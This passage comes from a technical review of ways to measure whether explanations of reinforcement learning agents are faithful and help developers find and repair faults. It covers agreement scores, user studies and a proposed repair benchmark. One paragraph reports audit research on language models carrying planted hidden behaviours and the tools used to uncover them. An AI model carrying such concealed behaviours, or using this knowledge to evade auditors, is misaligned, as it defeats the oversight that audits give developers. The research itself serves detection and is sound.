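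ReShap's scores also call for caution because they come from the full trees, while the printed trees have only three levels. We therefore don't know how closely the trees people actually read agree with the agent. Qian and colleagues also asked 50 people to work out a tree's action in four Ms. Pac-Man states, which tests whether people can follow a tree, not whether it matches the agent. The questions use feature values in the thousands, which fit the tree in the earlier paper but not the one in ReShap, so the participants may have been reading an outdated tree.

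### Is return a better measure?

Because of the LunarLander result, Qian and colleagues treat return as the main measure of a copy and agreement as a secondary one. This makes sense for someone who wants to run the copy in place of the network, but it is a poor rule for debugging.

Qian and colleagues describe the LunarLander DQN agent as one of their weaker ones, so a developer would probably want to know why it lands badly. The logistic copy earns nearly twice the agent's return, so it fails to reproduce at least some of the agent's faults. A developer who read the copy's weights might see a sensible controller and not find what is wrong with the agent.

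The tree isn't necessarily better for this purpose. It earns less than half the agent's return, and some of its crashes may come from its own mistakes. It agrees with the agent on 78% of steps, so if steps are independent, it would match the agent for ten steps in a row only about 8% of the time.

A developer could instead start the agent and the copy from the same states, with the same random numbers, and count how many of the agent's failures the copy reproduces. The copy should also fail in the same way. If the agent tips over on landing and the copy runs out of time in the air, the copy doesn't explain the fault. Average returns and success rates can't show whether the behavior matches. The original and rebuilt pole-balancing agents, for example, had similar success rates, but their movements were only weakly correlated.

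A copy that outscores the agent can still help the developer find the agent's mistakes. The logistic copy disagrees with the agent in 27% of states, and some of those disagreements must be improvements, at least in the states the copy reaches. To find them, the developer can make the agent take the copy's action at one disagreement at a time, let the agent continue, and see which changes raise the return.

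Expressing a copy's return as a percentage of the agent's exaggerates differences when the agent's return is close to zero and is misleading when it is negative. If an agent averages −100 and its copy −200, the copy has "200% of the return" but does worse. Reporting both raw returns avoids the problem.

### Disturbing the inputs an explanation calls important

Agreement applies only to explanations that predict an action. A list of important features or moments needs another test. Cheng and colleagues describe the common one, which is to disturb whatever the explanation calls critical and measure how much the agent's performance falls. If $J$ is the average return and $J_k$ is the average return after disturbing the $k$ most important inputs, the score is

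$$J - J_k$$

A bigger fall means higher fidelity, provided that each explanation is tested with the same number of disturbances. The reverse test disturbs the inputs that the explanation rates as unimportant, which should cause little change if the explanation is faithful.

To test explanations that point to moments in an episode, researchers usually disturb the agent's actions. StateMask, a method in the survey, trains a second network to decide when the agent can act at random without losing much reward, and treats the remaining steps as critical. Disturbing the agent's actions at just 10% of steps, chosen from those the method identifies as critical, can substantially reduce its reward.

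Other researchers measure the model's output instead of its performance. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) does so for programs that classify text by sentiment. If $p_i$ is the probability of the predicted class for text $i$, and $p'_i$ is its probability after masking the $k$ features with the largest SHAP values, fidelity over $M$ texts is

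$$\mathrm{FID}_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(p_i - p'_i)$$

The paper uses $k = 5$. A developer could apply the same formula to an agent by using the probability of its chosen action.

For a faulty agent, it is better to measure changes in the agent's output than changes in its performance. Suppose an explanation correctly ranks the small treasure as the most important input to the short-sighted agent. If the developer hides the small treasure, the agent will probably walk to the large one, and its return will rise from 1 to 10. The performance test would then give the correct explanation a score of −9. A test based on the agent's action would show that the small treasure matters, because the agent turns round when it is hidden.

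Both versions need a control that uses randomly chosen features. If masking the top five features lowers the action's probability by 0.40, and masking five random ones lowers it by 0.35, most of the drop comes from masking any five features. Impossible states and duplicate inputs cause the same problems here as they do when a developer scrambles a feature.

A high score doesn't show how the agent uses an input, either. An explanation could correctly name the distance to an obstacle as the most important input to a driving agent and still be wrong about whether the agent brakes at four metres or forty.

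### Other quantities called fidelity

Some papers use the word for things that can't be compared with any of these scores. Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, choose starting states so that an agent's episodes show as much of its behaviour as possible. They define the fidelity of a set of demonstrations $T$ as

$$\sum_{\tau \in T} \frac{|\tau|}{|T|}\,\big|\bar R - r_\tau\big|$$

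where $|\tau|$ is the length of an episode, $|T|$ is the total length of all episodes, $r_\tau$ is the episode's return and $\bar R$ is the average size of the returns. This measures how widely the returns vary. Two equally long episodes with returns of 20 and 40 have a fidelity of 10. Two with returns of 30 have a fidelity of 0, however accurately they represent an agent that always earns 30.

The formula doesn't involve a surrogate, although Qian and colleagues cite this work for the idea that fidelity measures how well a surrogate covers the original policy.

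*State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) defines "action fidelity" as the share of an agent's completed steps that it got right on the first attempt. This measures the agent's performance rather than the quality of an explanation. Developers should therefore check how a paper calculates its fidelity score before comparing it with another.

### Matching behaviour and matching reasons

A copy that matches the agent's actions in every tested state may still choose them in a different way. For example, the Pong agents that relied on the opponent's paddle would choose the same actions as a decision tree that tests the ball's position, until someone hid the opponent.

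In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) replay an agent's episodes and draw a graph of how named quantities affect one another, such as the numbers of each type of unit in a strategy game. They describe the graphs as "behaviorally faithful to the policy over collected trajectories" and say that they are not meant to recover the agent's internal reasoning.

To test the graphs, they predicted the agent's actions from them. The table gives the share of correct predictions:

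| Task | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| LunarLander | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

The test left out every state in which the graph had no arrow leading to the action, so the scores don't cover all of the agent's behaviour. The predictions also used inputs that the graph doesn't show as causes. An accurate prediction may therefore depend partly on an input that the explanation leaves out, so high accuracy doesn't confirm that the arrows are right.

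In an extreme case, Gross and colleagues found 82 taxi networks that behave identically. A model that perfectly copies the behavior of one copies the behavior of all of them, so it can't show how the networks differ internally.

Testing changed states helps explain an agent's action by showing which inputs the action depends on. For many repairs this is enough. A developer who knows that the Pong agent follows the opponent can change the inputs or the training episodes without knowing which neurons are involved. But two networks can respond identically to every change a developer tries and still calculate their actions differently, so a claim about the calculation requires evidence from inside the network, such as the effect of altering its internal values.

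### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on what the developer wants to find out:

| Question | Measure | Report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| What does the agent usually do? | Agreement on new episodes by the agent | Agreement for each action, and the best constant copy's score |
| How does it act in unusual situations? | Agreement on a fixed set of unusual states | How the states were chosen, and how often the agent reaches them |
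| Why did it fail in these episodes? | Share of its failures that the copy reproduces | How each one failed, and the first step at which they disagreed |
| What does it react to? | Agreement on changed states, or change in action after disturbing an input | The effect of random disturbances, and whether the states are possible |
| Which mismatches matter most? | Cost-weighted agreement | The unweighted score, and whose rewards or values set the costs |
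| Could the copy replace the agent? | Return retained | Both raw returns, and their spread across episodes |

All of these scores should be computed on the exact tree or rule set the developer reads, after any pruning. Their uncertainty should be calculated from the number of episodes, not the number of states, because successive states are very similar. Ten thousand states from 20 episodes may contain little more information than 20 independent observations.

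When a developer compares two agents through their copies, both copies need a similar score on the same measure. If a PPO agent's tree has 95% agreement and a DQN agent's tree has 75%, a test may appear only in the PPO tree because the DQN agent was harder to copy.

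## Measuring whether explanations help find and fix faults

An explanation can match the agent closely without helping a developer. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, interviewed ten people who use explanation methods in their work on reinforcement learning. One complained that a tool for a strategy game often reported that one unit attacked because it saw another. That is probably true, but the developer could have guessed it, and it doesn't suggest anything to change. Another said it is hard to tell whether an odd-looking decision is a mistake or a clever move. An accurate list of the inputs behind the decision doesn't show which it is.

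Some of the ten had better experiences. One worked on a self-driving car that often collided with other cars in roundabouts. The explanations indicated that the agent mistook the roundabout for an intersection and couldn't find the traffic lights, so the team added a separate module for roundabouts. Another saw from a saliency map that an agent was focusing on useless background, suspected a misleading reward setting, and fixed the problem by changing the algorithm. Such accounts of developers using explanations to fix real faults are rare. But they are anecdotes, and the developers might have found the faults without the explanations.

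### Five measures for debugging

Gyevnar and Towers propose testing explanations by asking people questions about the agent that have checkable answers, and by timing them. They describe five measures for debugging:

| Measure | What the person does | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | Predicts what the agent will do next | Suits many environments, and answers are easy to check | Reveals little about long-term behaviour, and guessing can be easy |
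| Goal | Picks the agent's overall goal from a list | Copes with variations in the environment | Researchers must write several reward functions and train an agent on each |
| Sub-goal | Predicts what the agent will try to achieve in the next few steps | Suits long episodes | Nobody agrees on what counts as a sub-goal |
| Change that alters the action | Identifies a change to the state that would make the agent act differently | Answers are easy to check by running the agent | Confirming that a change is the smallest takes a lot of computation |
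| Time taken | Answers one of the other questions against a hidden clock | Easy to record | Very noisy |

Each question also limits what the explanation may contain. An explanation that states the next action can't be tested by asking for the next action, and a counterfactual explanation reveals the answer to the fourth question.

In the treasure grid, a person could do well on some of these measures without being able to diagnose either fault. The short-sighted agent and the agent trained on clipped rewards both go to the small treasure, so someone who knows this will predict every action of both agents correctly. Asking about the goal doesn't reveal the short-sighted agent's fault either, because it trained on the same rewards as the healthy agent. Asking which change would alter the action distinguishes the two faults, because moving the large treasure closer changes only the short-sighted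 agent's action.

Gyevnar and Towers also recommend a control group that gets no explanation, because people may answer some questions well without one.

### Recognising an agent's goal or weakness

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, used the goal question with 100 people recruited online. They trained four DQN agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. Participants saw four kinds of explanation and picked the agent's goal from the list each time. They also rated how well each kind helped them understand the goal, from 1 to 5:

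| Explanation | Correct answers | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Guessing would give 25% accuracy. The reward forecast helped mainly with the agent that was trying to lose a life, because only that agent had negative rewards. For the other three goals, average accuracy was about 30%. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. People were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers with saliency maps, but only 24% of those answers were correct.

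The ratings would be a poor way to choose between these methods. People rated the sentence almost as highly as the video, although their accuracy with the sentence was close to chance. The total time a person spent on the survey correlated only weakly with their accuracy (0.325).

The video may have succeeded just because watching the agent helps, which a developer can do without any explanation method. Towers and colleagues compared their results with guessing, not with a group that had no explanation, so we can't tell from the study whether this is the case.

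Videos can mislead too, depending on who or what selects the clips. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, trained three agents to play Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river, jumping from log to log. One agent was well tuned. Another could see cars from too far away, which made it overcautious. The third lost 10,000 points instead of 200 for dying in the river, so it learned to stay out of the water. Its action values also started at 0 instead of 5,000, which gave it less reason to explore.

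The study recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of 77. Each person watched six of eleven kinds of video summary, most made up of clips about five seconds long. For example, some summaries showed the situations the agent met most often, and others those in which it was least certain what to do. The viewers, who thought the agents were human players, said where each player needed practice and how good it was.

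No kind of summary gave an accurate picture of all three agents. Sequeira and Gervasio scored the answers about practice from 0 to 1, where 0 meant a perfect match with the agent's record. Clips of rare situations scored 0.00 for the well-tuned agent but 0.75 for the overcautious one. A mixture of rare and frequent situations scored 0.01 and 0.04 for the same two agents. A summary with one clip of every type did badly overall and left viewers the least confident, perhaps because the variety confused them.

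Viewers thought the agent that avoided water needed practice everywhere, when its specific problem was getting onto the logs. However, the scores for this agent are unreliable because Sequeira and Gervasio assumed that an agent needed practice in the places where it died. This agent never died in the river because it never went in, so a viewer who correctly answered "the river" would have made the score worse.

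Even the correct answer would only have located the weakness. A developer would still have had to trace it to the penalty or the starting values.

### Finding planted faults

Wu and colleagues tested fault-finding more directly with LangXRL, a system that hides one object at a time from the agent's input and measures how much the action probabilities change. It then fills in a sentence, such as "I observed a pedestrian moving right, so I brake to avoid the pedestrian". Users can also edit what the agent observed and see how its behaviour changes.

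Only seven of the study's 14 participants were developers, and the others were users of their agents. For the fault-finding test, the researchers overrode ten decisions of a trained driving agent and asked the developers to report anything abnormal. With LangXRL, the developers together found 61 of 70 overridden decisions, or 87.1%. With written explanations from an older method, they found 66.2%.

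The paper reports this as 20.9% more abnormal behaviours and limitations identified. The difference is actually 20.9 percentage points, or about 32% in relative terms, and it covers only the overridden driving decisions. For limitations, participants only rated how much each system helped, with a median of 6 out of 7 for LangXRL and 5 for the older method. The baseline figure of 66.2% is also slightly puzzling, because it doesn't match any whole number out of 70.

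The developers reported 33 other driving decisions as abnormal while using LangXRL. Other practitioners agreed about 27 of them, which leaves six false alarms.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the explanations themselves, because LangXRL had an interactive display while the older method gave its explanations as plain text. The planted faults may also have been unusually easy to spot. When the researchers overrode an action, LangXRL combined the policy's reasons with an action the policy hadn't chosen, and one developer noticed that the explanations made sense for normal decisions but not for abnormal ones. A real fault comes from the policy itself, so its explanation could still sound sensible.

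Some participants didn't know which inputs to edit, especially in long episodes. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) instead lets people search recorded episodes for evidence. The user describes a clip through menus, such as one where the car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4, and the tool finds matching clips.

To create a fault, they combined two driving policies. The first drove normally until the car was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen. The second then took over and tried to crash. Eight graduate students used the search tool, and five others could only page through 40 clips that a program had selected as important. Everyone first saw two clips of the fault, learned that the agent was trying to crash, and suggested what might have triggered it. They then used their tool to check their suggestions. The scores run from 0 to 3, with 3 for choosing the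 exact trigger:

| | Search tool (8 people) | Selected clips (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger among the first suggestions | 2 | 4 |
| Average score before checking | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Exact trigger as the final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Average score after checking | 1.88 | 1.4 |

The people with the search tool started with fewer correct hypotheses and did better only after checking them. It isn't clear why they started behind, since both groups had just watched the same two clips. It may have been chance. The tool could also have influenced them, since they had already used it in a practice task and three of them suggested causes that had never come up in that task, such as speed.

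How people checked their ideas is more informative. One user wasn't sure whether the trigger was lane 2, being above another car, or both, and ran searches to find out. The people given selected clips couldn't search for counterexamples, and three of them replaced the exact trigger with a vaguer one. A developer with a log of states and actions can run the same kind of search with a few lines of code.

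With 13 people, the final difference between four of eight and one of five could easily be due to chance. The lead researcher also sat in on every session and knew which tool each person had. Amitai and colleagues argue that any influence was the same for both groups, but a researcher who hopes one tool will do better may unintentionally encourage its users more.

### Scoring the repair

Nobody in these studies had to repair an agent's training. EvalXRL, the benchmark that Rachum and colleagues proposed in August 2026, would judge explanation methods by the repairs they lead to. (LEGIBLE had already raised agents' returns by enforcing extracted rules, but that was a test of one method.) Each trial would go as follows:

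1. The researchers plant a malfunction by changing the training code or the environment.
2. A language model working as a coding agent takes the developer's role. It receives the source code, the faulty agent and a package for one explanation method, containing papers, software and instructions.
3. The coding agent runs the method as often as its budget allows, tries experiments, changes the code, retrains the faulty agent and submits the result.
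4. A separate copy of the environment, which the coding agent can't alter, measures how well the repaired agent performs.

The researchers list nine candidate malfunctions. These include reward clipping and a discount factor of 0.3 in the treasure grid, as well as a temperature sensor that reads 5 °C too high in a data centre's cooling system. Some, such as traffic lights trained on quiet periods and then used at rush hour, involve no mistake in the code.

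The results can be compared with two controls, one where the coding agent has no explanation method and one where it gets a plain description of the fault.

The repair score is

$$\frac{P_{\text{post}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}}$$

where $P$ is the performance of the repaired, broken or healthy agent. If the broken agent scores 40, the repaired one 70 and the healthy one 100, the repair score is $(70-40)/(100-40) = 0.5$. Suppose the coding agent can get the broken agent to 58 without any explanation, for a score of 0.3. The explanation method then earns $0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$. If the coding agent could have reached 82 by itself, for a score of 0.7, the method earns −0.2.

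The control that is given a description of the fault shows how much perfect information about it can improve the score. If this control reaches 94, its score is 0.9, which is 0.6 higher than with no explanation in the first case. The method achieved a third of that gain. The control falls 0.1 short of a full score because the repair is difficult to carry out. Rachum and colleagues expect such a gap, but they don't treat this control as a strict upper limit, because a good explanation might point to the fix more directly than a description of the fault does.

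The main score is cut off at 0 and 1, which can hide harm. Suppose the coding agent makes no improvement without an explanation, and a misleading explanation leads it to make a change that lowers performance from 40 to 25. Both scores are 0, but without the cut-off the score with the explanation is −0.25. Rachum and colleagues therefore plan to report scores with and without the cut-off.

The paper presents a design and hypotheses but no results. The researchers say their next step is a pilot, and no preprint with results seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

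### When an explanation makes the diagnosis worse

Rachum and colleagues expect some explanations to do harm by reporting something true that isn't the cause of the fault. In the treasure grid, for example, an attribution method could correctly show that the clipped agent ignores the size of a treasure. A developer might conclude that the network has trouble reading that input, then rescale it and retrain without removing the clipping that caused the fault.

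Their minimum of six runs per combination of method and malfunction would probably be too few to confirm the prediction. With six pairs of runs, one of the tests they suggest, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, can't give a p-value below $1/2^6 \approx 0.016$, even if the explanation makes every repair worse. Nine malfunctions and four methods make 36 combinations to test, so if only one is harmful, their correction for multiple tests requires a p-value of about $0.05/36 \approx 0.0014$. Ten pairs could achieve this, since $1/2^{10} \approx 0.001$. They plan to choose the final number of runs after the pilot.

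The closest evidence comes from audits of language models. *AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of 56 language models with planted hidden behaviours. An automated investigator tries to uncover these behaviours using different sets of tools. Tools that did well when tested alone often failed to improve the investigator's results. Some tools that inspect a model's internals helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only query the model. The most effective of these used other language models to write varied prompts.

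*Pando* (2026) trained 720 language models to follow small decision trees over ten inputs, then compared ways of predicting each model's decisions. When a model explained its decisions truthfully, prompting it worked at least as well as every method that inspected its internals. Rachum and colleagues also cite ALMANACS, a 2023 benchmark in which no explanation method did better than giving no explanation when one language model had to predict another's behaviour.

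These results may not carry over directly, because most reinforcement learning agents can't answer questions about themselves. But a developer can put an agent in altered situations and see what it does, much like prompting a language model in different ways. It therefore seems sensible to try a few such experiments first, and to judge a more elaborate explanation method by whether it improves on them.

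### Could a good repair score mislead?

A coding agent can repair a fault without understanding it. For example, it could reset all of the short-sighted treasure agent's settings to standard values and retrain it. This would restore the discount factor and give a repair score of 1, even if the explanation didn't help. Subtracting the score that the coding agent gets without an explanation corrects for this. But if the coding agent can already repair the fault this way by itself, even an excellent explanation can't score above zero.

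A coding agent can also understand a fault and still get a low repair score. If the treasure agent has both faults, a coding agent that finds and removes only the clipping scores 0, because fixing either fault alone has no visible effect.

Rachum and colleagues considered judging whether the coding agent had identified the cause, but decided to use such judgments only as notes because they would be subjective. Part of this check could be quite objective for planted faults, because the researchers know what was changed in the code or environment and could record whether the submitted repair reverses or compensates for it.

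Planted faults also differ from natural ones. Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that their list lacks data-processing errors and mismatches between the software versions used in training and in operation. They chose faults whose diagnosis requires thinking about behaviour. Explanations ought to help most with such faults, so the results could overstate how useful the methods would be on a typical project. Taking faults from the issue trackers of software libraries would help, though such faults are often hard to separate from the project they occurred in.

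The coding agent also knows that something is wrong. A developer often doesn't, and may waste days trying to fix a healthy agent because an explanation looks odd. The repair score can't measure this, because $P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}$ is zero for a healthy agent. A benchmark could include some healthy agents and count how often an explanation leads to a change that makes them worse.

Testing one method at a time may underestimate methods that complement each other, such as the counterfactual outcomes and value breakdowns that Amitai and colleagues combined. But the all-in-one summaries in the Frogger study were confusing, which suggests that adding more to an explanation doesn't always help. Clearer instructions or better examples could also raise a method's score without any change to the method.

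Finally, an explanation that helps a language model may not help a person. A coding agent can read a decision tree with hundreds of leaves in seconds, while a person may give up. Rachum and colleagues suggest comparing the coding agent's verdicts with those of about 12 people who have software experience. Until then, they would use the benchmark to filter out methods that don't help a language model, reasoning that these are unlikely to help a person.

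That assumption seems doubtful for methods that produce images or videos. A language model could easily miss a visual clue like the motionless ship in the Space Invaders study, especially if it received the images as numbers. The filter is more convincing for rules, trees and written explanations. The difference between models and people matters much less for a team that already leaves its debugging to a coding agent.
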